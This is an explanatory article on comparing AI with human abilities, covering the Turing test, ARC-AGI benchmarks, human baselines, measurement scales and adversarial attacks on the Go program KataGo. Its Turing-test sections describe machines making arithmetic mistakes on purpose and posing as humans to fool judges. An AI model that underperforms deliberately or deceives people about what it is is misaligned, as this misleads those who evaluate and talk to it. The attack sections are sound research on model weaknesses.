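# Measuring AI against human abilities when it already exceeds some of them

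## What does it mean to measure AI against people?

AI evaluation means finding out what an artificial intelligence system can do, how well and how reliably. It has included comparisons with people since 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges text messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and tries to tell which is which. Later comparisons used chess matches, bar exams and intelligence tests. Many AI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. People who describe AI this way tend to assume that there is a single human level and that any machine is below, at or above it.

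Current AI systems can exceed people at some hard tasks and still fail at tasks people can do. By July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem in mathematics. Yet the same model scored puzzlingly low on a set of two-dimensional puzzle games, all of which people can solve, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, closed that gap within weeks. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 report from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the games, found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. In November, *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra and seven other models on 2,876 questions about pictures. Three people had independently answered every question correctly. Astra answered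 only 27.5% of the counting questions correctly at least once in three tries, and no other model did better.

Researchers call such a profile uneven, or "jagged". Even the weak spots are hard to describe in general terms. Su and colleagues had removed the questions that models already answered reliably, so 27.5% applies only to the harder counting questions that remained. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) found that six leading models did well on challenging tasks that included counting objects, and that Astra matched people at spatial reasoning in two dimensions. How close a model is to human level therefore varies between tasks and sometimes within one.

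The unevenness also depends on the yardstick. *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a 2025 Scientific American essay by Deni Ellis Béchard, argues that AI looks uneven and people do not because people have set themselves as the standard. Humans, whose skulls limit how much they can store, would look just as uneven on a scale based on another kind of mind.

### Target, source and reference point

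People can play three roles in an evaluation. They are the target when the machine should think or behave as a person does. They are the source of the test when the evaluator borrows tasks, or a list of abilities to cover, from psychology. They are the reference point for the scale when the evaluator reports the machine's score relative to human performance.

Turing's game, taken as a test, makes people the target, since a machine wins by passing for a person. People are the source when a test draws on a theory of human abilities. A typical example is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which places general intelligence at the top, ten broad abilities such as quantitative reasoning and short-term memory below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Hernández-Orallo (2016) observes in *AI Evaluation* that the broad abilities roughly match the subfields of AI research, which makes the theory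 tempting to borrow. He also describes a ranking that uses people only as a reference point. It rates machines on each task as sub-human (worse than most people), par-human, super-human (better than most), strong super-human (better than all) or optimal (no system can do better).

An evaluator can accept any of these roles without the others. Suppose a psychologist wants a program that subtracts the way seven-year-olds do, forgetting to borrow where children forget and slowing down where they slow down. People are the target, but a computer can generate the subtraction problems at random. The score is the share of the program's answers that match the children's, right or wrong, so a pocket calculator would fail because it makes no mistakes. The test doesn't measure whether the program subtracts better than people.

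Someone could then give that calculator the arithmetic section of a standard intelligence test and report that it got all twenty questions right. The questions come from psychology, but the report doesn't include people's scores, and no one expects the calculator to reason like a person.

An engineer might instead generate multiplications of any length, including some far too long for a psychologist's test, and report that the calculator does in one second what takes a trained clerk an hour. Human performance serves only as the unit of measurement here. According to Hernández-Orallo, machines began to calculate better than people in the nineteenth century.

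Real evaluations often mix these roles, so it helps to ask which one a given result concerns. ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games that Astra mastered, involves all three. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which makes human learning the target. The games require only "core knowledge", the basic notions of objects, number and space that developmental psychologists attribute to young children. The scoring uses tested people as the reference point, comparing the model's actions with theirs. Astra's efficient use of actions is a result about that comparison, and it leaves open whether the model learns new skills in general as people do.

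In other cases only one role matters. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests recognition of words, animals and faces hidden in images, drawing on Gestalt psychology, the study of how people see wholes in scattered parts. Seven participants recognised 66% of a sample, and the best of 11 models recognised about 30% of the full set. One proposed use is a check that keeps bots off websites. That use depends only on the gap in scores, so a website owner need not care whether a better model would see the way people do.

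### Benchmarks and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare systems. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. The baseline therefore depends on the tasks as well as the people, as *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows. This benchmark from Google consists of elementary tasks such as counting coffee mugs in a photograph. Four people worked separately on each of 315 starting questions, with pen and paper and without calculators, web search or AI. Individual answers were right 80.3% of the time. The team then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with those that an audit found ambiguous or otherwise faulty. On the remaining 136 questions, the human figure was 90.8%, an increase due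 only to the selection of questions, since the people and their working conditions were the same.

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on a single attempt and appeared to outscore people. The comparison is loose, because the models also answered three variants of each question that the human raters never saw. Kelly and colleagues also measured consistency, by asking how often a model would get four closely related questions right on four attempts each, or sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. The top five averaged 85.8%. Each human rater answered each starting question only once, so the study can compare models with people on accuracy but not on consistency.

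Most human baselines come with far less detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images. Of these reports, 49 give a human baseline, only one states a time limit for the people involved, and only one states the resolution of their screens. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading the quality of benchmarks, gives full marks for human baselines only to benchmarks that state human performance and explain how it was obtained, including whether the people were average or expert.

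The meaning of "superhuman" also depends on which people the AI is compared with. In Hernández-Orallo's ranking, a system must beat most people to count as superhuman. In the glossary of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), the word can mean better than either average or the best human performance. The strictest sense, better than the best human performance on a task, leaves the least room for dispute, provided the speaker names the task and the people.

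A benchmark can have an excellent baseline and still measure the wrong thing. The measurement target is the property an evaluation is meant to measure, such as reasoning ability or usefulness at a job. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the general ability it is meant to measure. Law exams are the standard example of a test whose construct validity is in doubt for AI. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, but *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that this does not show it could practise law as well as a person with the same score. People who do well on the exam tend to have the other skills a lawyer needs, so the exam can stand in for those skills, but a machine that does well on it may lack them.

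Benchmarks can also saturate, which means that scores get so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates systems. ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% on it by September and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% by December. Both scores depend on the harness, the software that passes the games to the model and returns the model's moves. ARC Prize gave Astra 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next, but 62.7% with one that kept only the notes the model chose to carry forward. A comparison between AI and people therefore needs to state the test conditions for both.

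When AI systems saturate a benchmark, researchers usually replace it with a harder one. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that a human baseline measured on the old questions is of little use on the new ones. Researchers then have to recruit and test people again, or find a scale that carries over from one set of questions to the next.

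### What a score can state

A score on a norm-referenced scale shows where the test-taker stands within a reference group. Percentiles work this way, and so does IQ, which psychologists set so that the adult average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. A score on a criterion-referenced scale shows what the test-taker can do, regardless of how others perform. Romero and colleagues give the example of how many two-digit numbers a person can remember.

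Norm-referenced scales score a test-taker by comparison with other people, so they stop working where there are no people to compare with. Under the bell curve that IQ assumes, about one person in a billion scores above 190, or eight people alive today, and the expected number above 200 is roughly a tenth of a person. Beyond that point, the scale cannot distinguish a machine from an even better one. A count of remembered numbers has no such ceiling, but nobody can say how many remembered numbers equal one step up in, for example, verbal reasoning.

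Scales also differ in the comparisons they support. The psychologist S. S. Stevens drew up the standard classification in 1946, and *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies it to AI. A scale's type depends on how far one can change its numbers without changing what they mean. Leaving aside nominal scales, which only sort things into kinds, three types matter here.

| Scale | Changes that preserve the meaning | Comparisons it supports | Example |
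|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | Which is greater | Finishing places in a race |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Also the size of differences | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Also "twice as much" | Temperature in kelvin, time in seconds |

Measured from absolute zero, a day at 20 °C (about 293 kelvin) is 3.5% hotter than one at 10 °C (about 283 kelvin). Dividing the Celsius figures gives a misleading ratio of two because zero on that scale is only the point at which water freezes. The Rankine scale also starts at absolute zero and differs from kelvin only in the size of its unit, so both scales give the same ratios. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) uses this fact to check a proposed scale of machine ability. If the scale is a true ratio scale, rebuilding it around a different reference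 machine should change only the unit.

Just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, a model that goes from 40% to 80% on a benchmark is not necessarily twice as able. It has answered twice as many questions, but an easier or harder set would have given two other percentages in a different ratio. As measures of ability, such scores support at best a ranking. Measuring how close AI is to human level requires at least an interval scale, because closeness is a distance, and a separate scale for each ability on which the machine's standing differs.

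People can still serve as the reference point for machines that far outdo them. The Celsius scale was based on water, which freezes at 0 and boils at 100, but it also works for the surface of the Sun, at about 5,500 degrees, where no liquid water could exist. Romero and colleagues note that many units of measurement began with a consensus on a convenient and familiar reference point.

Horsepower is the closer parallel. *Unbridled mental power* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) compares AI's relation to the human mind with the engine's relation to the horse. James Watt needed to explain steam engines to customers who knew horses, so he set one horsepower at 33,000 foot-pounds per minute (about 746 watts), roughly the rate at which a horse turned a mill. One SpaceX Starship exceeds 100 million horsepower, according to *100,000,000 CROWPOWER and no horses on the moon*, an essay on the personal website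 taylor.town. If Watt had rated engines by percentile among horses, every engine stronger than the strongest horse would have received the same top score.

Horsepower survived as a unit because power is defined as work divided by time, without reference to horses. The horse only set the unit's size. It is much less certain that cognitive abilities can be defined independently of people. The comparison is also limited because horsepower measures only one thing that horses do, so a rocket's horsepower doesn't show whether it could carry a rider along a mountain path.

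Researchers disagree about how far people should serve as target and source. Some think developers should keep building AI to resemble human intelligence, and evaluators should measure how closely it does. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, has defended this view, and ARC Prize's definition of AGI reflects it. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) draws on cognitive science for ways to test the resemblance.

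The rival view is that evaluation must cover behaviour far outside the range of human minds. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) ask for a "universal" measure that does not favour any particular kind of intelligent system. Such a measure can still use human units. For example, Hernández-Orallo later worked with Romero and colleagues on scales whose levels reflect the share of the world's population that would succeed at a task.

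## Why make human intelligence the target?

People want AI to resemble human intelligence for different reasons. In Turing's game, successfully imitating a person counts as evidence that a machine thinks. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that measuring intelligence requires first choosing a range of tasks, and that the human range is the only one evaluators can work with. A group of cognitive scientists wants machines to resemble people because such machines could help explain the mind and would suit some jobs better than more capable ones. These reasons call for different machines, since a program could pass for a person in conversation and still learn new skills slowly, or learn as fast as a person but make quite different mistakes.

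### Imitation

Turing's 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposes a game as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think, which he thought too vague to discuss. In the first version, a man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which while the man tries to pass for the woman. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place. The interrogator can raise any subject, and typing the answers keeps voice and appearance from affecting the result.

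One of Turing's sample questions asks the machine to add 34957 and 70764. The machine pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. Turing does not explain the error, but forgetting to carry the one from the tens column to the hundreds produces the same answer. Later, he considers the objection that an interrogator could identify the machine by its accuracy at arithmetic, and replies that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose.

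To pass Turing's imitation game, a machine that adds better than people has to hide it. In 1950 that was a small complication, because machines outdid people at little except calculation. A current model would also reveal itself by answering in nine languages or drafting a contract in four seconds, and each new ability gives it more to hide. Turing also saw that machines might do something that ought to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and would then lose the game. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if some machine does play the game well. On that reading, passing is evidence of thought, although a machine that fails may also be thinking.

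Machines can now pass the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported the results of a three-party version of the test. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes the set-up. The researchers recruited 126 students and 158 people from an online panel, and randomly assigned each to be a judge or a human witness. Each judge chatted with a witness and a program on a split screen for five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. If judges could not tell the two apart, they would choose the program in 50% of games.

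Jones and Bergen tried two sets of instructions. One told the model only that it was taking part in a Turing test. The other told it to play an introverted young person familiar with internet culture and slang. With the character, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, significantly more than the people it played against, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56%, which is not significantly different from chance. Without the character, they won 36% and 38% respectively. Both figures are still higher than Turing's forecast that by about the year 2000 a machine would fool an average interrogator at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning.

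The researchers then repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations. When told to play the character, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa-3.1-405B again won 56%. The judges were no better at identifying LLaMa with the extra time. GPT-5's win rate was lower than GPT-4.5's 73%, but this difference is harder to interpret because both the model and the conversation length had changed.

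GPT-4.5's win rate was 37 percentage points lower without a character, though it had the same knowledge and reasoning ability under both sets of instructions. According to Dolan, judges mostly made small talk, and they tended to take a witness for human if it made typing errors, didn't know about some topic or answered directly without sounding formal. Bergen explains in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models were winning because they made mistakes as a human would, and concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". But a higher win rate doesn't always mean a closer likeness. A perfect copy of a person would win half its games, so GPT-4.5's 73% means that it matched the judges' idea of a person better than real people did.

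The judges are also unreliable. They picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, over a real person in 23% of the five-minute games and 17% of the longer ones. Chollet objects to the Turing test because it leaves the definition of intelligence to judges who have no clear definition themselves. The format also matters. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* covers an earlier version in which the judge met one witness at a time. OpenAI's GPT-4o passed as human 77% of the time with one prompt, while real people passed 71% of the time. In the three-party game, where judges could compare two witnesses side by side and the prompts were different, the same model won 21% of the time.

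The game still has merits that most benchmarks lack. The judge can ask anything and follow up on the answer, so a model cannot pass by memorising a test set. The results also help show whether people chatting with strangers online can tell when they are talking to a machine. Resemblance to humans is the right thing to measure for that purpose, although a high score is worrying because it means judges often mistook the machine for a person.

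### Scope

Chollet's argument for a human target begins with the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result that any two search or optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A simple prediction example shows why. Suppose a program is given the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and has to predict the third. After 0, 0, one program predicts 0 and another predicts 1. If all three-digit strings are equally likely, 000 turns up as often as 001, so both programs are right half the time. The first program does better only if digits tend to repeat. Any method that beats chance does so because its assumptions fit its problems in some way.

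Chollet points out that the theorem alone doesn't show that human intelligence is narrow. The theorem gives every conceivable problem equal weight, but the universe has particular laws and presents only some of those problems. A single method might in principle work on all the problems the universe does present. If the human mind were such a method, AI researchers could complete their field's work by copying it.

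Intelligence tests cannot settle whether human intelligence is general. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this pattern *g*. But test designers include only tasks that people can do, and they check a test's validity against things that people value, such as success at school. *g* therefore describes what human abilities have in common on tasks chosen for humans.

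Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness to show how an ability can be both general and specialised. If researchers tested a large group of people on a sprint, a marathon, a swim and sit-ups, the results would correlate, and a statistician could extract a general factor of fitness. This would not mean that a very fit person can handle any physical task, since human bodies cannot function on the surface of Venus or in most of the Earth's oceans. But because evolution favours adaptability, people can do far more than the savanna life they evolved for required, including climbing Everest and playing basketball. Chollet thinks the mind can likewise do surprisingly more than it evolved to do, but only a tiny part of what is possible.

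His evidence is a set of problems at which people do badly. They struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers because it takes more working memory than they have. Given a few points on a plane, they can find a nearly optimal shortest route through all of them almost at a glance. Asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than one of the simplest rules, which is to always go to the farthest unvisited point. Although the two problems look alike, only the first resembles finding one's way on foot. People are also excellent at navigating and packing shapes in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do either in four.

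Chollet concludes from this that general intelligence is a matter of degree and always relative to a scope, the range of tasks in question. Evaluators have to choose a scope, and for now the space of "human-relevant tasks" is the only one they can meaningfully approach. He therefore considers a human frame of reference legitimate and "necessary", and rejects attempts to place all intelligence on one absolute scale without reference to people. He says that future systems could surpass human intelligence, either by learning more efficiently than people within the human scope or by covering a broader one.

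The theorem and the examples make a good case that a measure of intelligence needs a stated scope. Whether that scope should be human depends on what "human-relevant" means. It could mean tasks that people can do, or the much larger group of tasks whose results matter to people. For example, a delivery company cares about short routes through ten thousand stops. No person could find one by eye, but a computer can instantly add up the length of any proposed route, so an evaluator could rank machines on the task without a human score. Evaluators may well have to limit their tests to tasks that matter to people, since they have no reason to spend money on others, but it doesn't follow that they have to limit them to tasks people can do.

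Chollet has a better reason for staying close to human abilities. He wants to compare how people and machines learn, and the comparison is fair only if both start with similar knowledge. Researchers already know something about what people know at the start.

### Efficiency at acquiring skills

Chess shows why Chollet measures learning rather than performance. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that are useful for other things too. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no such abilities, and its methods carried over to little besides similar board games. Chollet says developers can "buy" skill at any task known in advance by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data. As an example of adding training data, he cites OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, which learned from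 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top players in a version of the game with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. What counts is how much skill a system gains over a scope of tasks, relative to its priors (what it knows at the start), its experience (what it learns from practice) and the difficulty of generalising from one to the other. For a single task, a simplified version of his formula is:

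skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full measure averages this over the tasks in scope, weighted by how much each matters, and over the possible courses of training. Chollet expresses priors and experience as information relevant to the task, relative to the length of the shortest computer program that solves it. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples do not provide. Suppose two systems with priors of 0.1 reach the same skill at a new game, with the same generalisation difficulty. One needs experience worth 0.3 and the other needs 1.9. Adding priors and experience gives denominators of 0.4 and 2.0, so the first system scores five times as high, although an observer who saw them play only after training could not tell them apart.

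Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet devised the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) as a practical approximation. In the original puzzles, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The small number of examples limits experience. Generalisation difficulty comes from keeping the test puzzles secret, so that developers cannot prepare for them. To control priors, Chollet allows only core knowledge, which includes objects, numbers, space and the notion that some things pursue goals. He excludes language and even arrows, because people have to learn what they mean.

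The later versions follow the same principles. ARC-AGI-2 has harder grid puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. A preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the first version in December 2024, using a very large amount of computing power. According to Faisal, the latest scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 come from results that ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026. Contest entries have to run offline. The two harnesses differ in how much of its earlier reasoning a model keeps between moves.

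| Version | Conditions | Best score | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Contest, private puzzles | 91.25% | Fields Model |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Contest | 72.56% | Tufa Labs |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness | 81.2% | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Harness that preserves reasoning | 100% | GPT-6.2 Astra |

Scores have risen quickly. The winning contest score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24.03% a year earlier. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported ARC-AGI-3 scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the benchmark.

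It is unclear how far these scores measure intelligence in Chollet's sense. Under his 2019 rules, a test of this kind assumes a particular set of priors, and evaluators should not use it on systems with more. Large language models have trained on much of humanity's written record. The puzzles deliberately leave out words and symbols, which makes most of that knowledge useless, but models may also have practised on similar puzzles. The score measures efficiency within a game, such as the number of actions a model takes, and doesn't adjust for the experience the model had before the game began. People also bring a lifetime of experience, but nobody has put the two kinds of experience on a common scale.

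The contest entries raise the same problem. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, its agents test guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions and record in files what they have confirmed or ruled out. The model has no training on the test games, so it has to learn each one by playing, much as Chollet intended. But the system runs on a language model of 176 billion parameters, and Frieder credits its rank to many separate design and training choices, so some of the ingenuity is the engineer's. Faisal mentions another entry, a model of 76 million parameters trained from scratch, which scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. That is far lower, but the smaller model might come out ahead on a measure that divides by priors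 and experience.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, calls the model's success on the games impressive but no proof of AGI. He expects it to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world. Astra condensed the rules of each game into a set of symbols and used them to plan its moves, and Marcus regards the robustness of this method as the key unknown. Results from office work give some support to his doubt about real-world tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A high ARC score also doesn't show whether a model found the rule a person would find, which the ConceptARC study examined separately.

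### Science and service

Chollet calls his target "human-like", but a machine could meet it without thinking like a person. It would need to learn human tasks from human starting points at least as efficiently as people do, though its mistakes could be very different from theirs. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues use the term more strictly. They call a system human-level if it matches people's accuracy, and human-like if it also reproduces people's errors, uncertainty and spread of answers. They accept that benchmarks such as ARC-AGI have other goals.

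They define likeness by behaviour, so a system could qualify even if its internal workings were nothing like a brain's. But many benchmarks for social and moral reasoning cannot detect this likeness, because they mark each answer against a single correct label. Ying and colleagues checked the labels of nine of these benchmarks, which cover subjects such as irony, moral permissibility and what characters in a story believe. They took 30 items from each and asked 117 people to rate the possible answers on a slider from 0 to 100, and to say how confident they were in each rating.

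On average, people's answers agreed with the official label 69.7% of the time. Agreement was 88% for simple ethical questions and 72% for moral permissibility. On a benchmark that asks whether a remark is supportive, it was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. That benchmark labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as "unsupportive", but participants rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. A model that gave the official label would have disagreed with most of the people in the study.

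The researchers chose benchmarks on subjective matters, so we can infer little from the 69.7% about benchmarks in mathematics or programming. They collected 2,685 ratings on 270 items, about ten per item, which is enough to show that the labels are often doubtful but too few to establish how opinion divides on any one item, which is what they ultimately want to know. With ten respondents, a measured split of 60 to 40 has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

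With enough respondents, an evaluator could compare the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of people's answers. Suppose 60% of people consider an act permissible and 40% do not. One model answers "permissible" every time, and another does so in 60% of its runs. If the official label is "permissible", the first model scores 100% and the second 60%. But the second model matches the human distribution exactly, while the first is off by 40 percentage points. A researcher who wants to simulate a thousand survey respondents needs the second model, but someone asking for advice is unlikely to want an answer that changes from one conversation to the next.

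A model's errors can be informative if people make the same ones. In a well-known photograph of a blue and black dress, some people saw the true colours and others saw white and gold. A model that always named the true colours could not help a psychologist explain this disagreement, but one that reproduced it might. However, matching behaviour alone would not prove that the model and human vision work the same way.

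Ying and colleagues also list practical uses for human-like models, which can stand in for participants in pilot studies or for customers in product tests. They may also make better partners, because people can more easily predict the behaviour of something that reasons as they do. Tutoring is a less obvious case. A tutoring system has to foresee that a pupil will forget to carry the one, so its model of the pupil should make the same mistake, but its own sums should be right.

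In other jobs, resembling humans would be a defect. Ying and colleagues name theorem proving, writing programs and predicting protein structure as tasks where copying human errors may be counterproductive. Similarly, a system that checks drug doses should not become careless late in a shift, as a person might. A convincing likeness to humans can also harm people. Jones calls the Turing test "a game about lying", and Bergen warns of bots that persuade people to hand over their social security numbers.

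### When a system exceeds people in places

Imitation stops working as a measure of ability once a system exceeds humans at some abilities. Suppose two models can both imitate a person convincingly, but one is better than the other at everything. Both will win about half their imitation games, so the results cannot be used to rank them and will not change if the better model improves further.

Chollet's scope argument holds up better, but only in part. Evaluators still have to say which tasks they mean, and human interests remain a sensible guide to the choice, but human performance is less useful as a reference point than it was. ARC Prize describes its benchmarks as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so it looks for tasks that people can learn and machines can't. As the gap closes on one kind of task, the foundation moves to another. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4,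 planned for early 2027, will test the invention of new ideas. This approach is good for finding where machines still fall short, but by design it doesn't measure how far ahead they are elsewhere. A system that learned every human skill as efficiently as people and one that learned them ten times as efficiently would meet the foundation's definition of AGI equally well.

The arguments from science and service still mostly hold, because they never depended on people being ahead of machines. A model of human arithmetic is just as useful to a psychologist if other machines add faster. But these arguments apply only where someone needs human behaviour reproduced or predicted, and they give no reason to model a whole system on people. Jones and Bergen's results suggest that such a system may be unnecessary. GPT-4.5 produced convincing human conversation when its instructions described a character,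 but usually failed to when they did not. For a system like GPT-4.5, acting like a person is one more skill that evaluators can test alongside arithmetic.

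## Why test beyond the range of human abilities?

The case against a human target begins with the idea that human minds are one kind among many. In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman described a "space of possible minds". Shanahan (2018) explains in *The Space of Possible Minds* that it includes the minds that evolved on Earth, any that evolved elsewhere, any that could have evolved but never did, and every artificial mind that people might build. Sloman did not rank these minds from lower to higher. According to Yampolskiy (2014) in *The Universe of Minds*, he thought the space had many breaks, with neither a single line dividing things with minds from things without nor a smooth scale connecting them.

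In the *Preface* to *The Measure of All Minds*, Hernández-Orallo (2017) proposes a similar range for evaluators to cover, which he calls the machine kingdom. It includes any interactive system, whether biological, artificial or hybrid, and whether an individual or a group. Examples are a chatbot, a swarm of robots, and a person with a computer. Psychologists have mostly used people as the yardstick, even for other animals, but Hernández-Orallo wants a science of measurement that treats living things as special cases.

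If human abilities cover only a small part of the range of possible abilities, a test based on what people do measures the rest poorly. For example, a standard hearing test stops at 8,000 hertz because human speech lies below that. Many bats would seem hard of hearing on this test, although they hear frequencies several times higher than any person can.

Nobody knows how small a region humans occupy in the space of possible minds. Yampolskiy's proof that there are infinitely many possible minds is weak evidence that the region is small, because it treats minds as software, and two programs can differ only in a line that never runs. Developers also don't pick AI systems at random from this space. They train language models on human writing, which probably keeps the models closer to people than most possible minds would be. Cases in which human-derived tests went wrong are better evidence for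 testing beyond the human range. Such tests can miss abilities that no person has, failures that no person would show, and properties with no human counterpart, such as the ability to make exact copies of oneself.

### A strange move and a strange weakness

The board game Go has provided clear examples of both unfamiliar abilities and unfamiliar failures in AI. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling all of its liberties, which are the empty points next to the group.

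In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators, but AlphaGo won the game, and players came to admire the move. An evaluator who scored the program by how often it chose the experts' preferred move would have marked it down. Winning doesn't prove that every move was good, but the rules of Go determine the winner whatever experts think of the moves, so evaluators could recognise AlphaGo's strength without fully understanding it.

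The failures became known six years later, in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat it. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo, rather than against itself as Go programs usually do. It learned only from its own side of the games and used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

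The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that chose moves without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after KataGo's last move that it would win by about 134 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by about 86. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 of its next games.

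Researchers repeated the training against the repaired version of KataGo and got an attacker that used a different method. It builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

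More search helped KataGo, but not enough. Go programs measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions they examine before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. These are the attacker's results against KataGo without the rule on passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
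| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures could easily be off by ten percentage points because they come from only 50 games each. But ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so hardly anyone could use that much search as a defence. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and let it search each position with a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

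The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it, but people can copy its method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without any computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically any person or machine. In a game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, he set up the inner group by move 36 and surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other leading Go programs. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to replicate.

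Ratings from games against people had not revealed this weakness. A rating system gives each player one number, and the player with the higher number should usually win. Here the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker, so no set of numbers can rank them all correctly. KataGo's rating was accurate for the games it was based on, but opponents in those games were trying to play well, which rarely led to large rings under attack. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness. A rating would have revealed just as little about move 37, because it reflects whether a program won, not whether it won in a way people would recognise.

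KataGo had also played a vast number of games against itself without learning to defend its rings. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved* suggested this may be because the network judges whether a group is safe by passing a count of liberties from stone to stone. This shortcut would work in more than 99.9% of cases, but in a ring the count could travel all the way round and include the same liberties twice. The commenter put the probability that something like this was happening at over 70%.

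### Attempts to repair it

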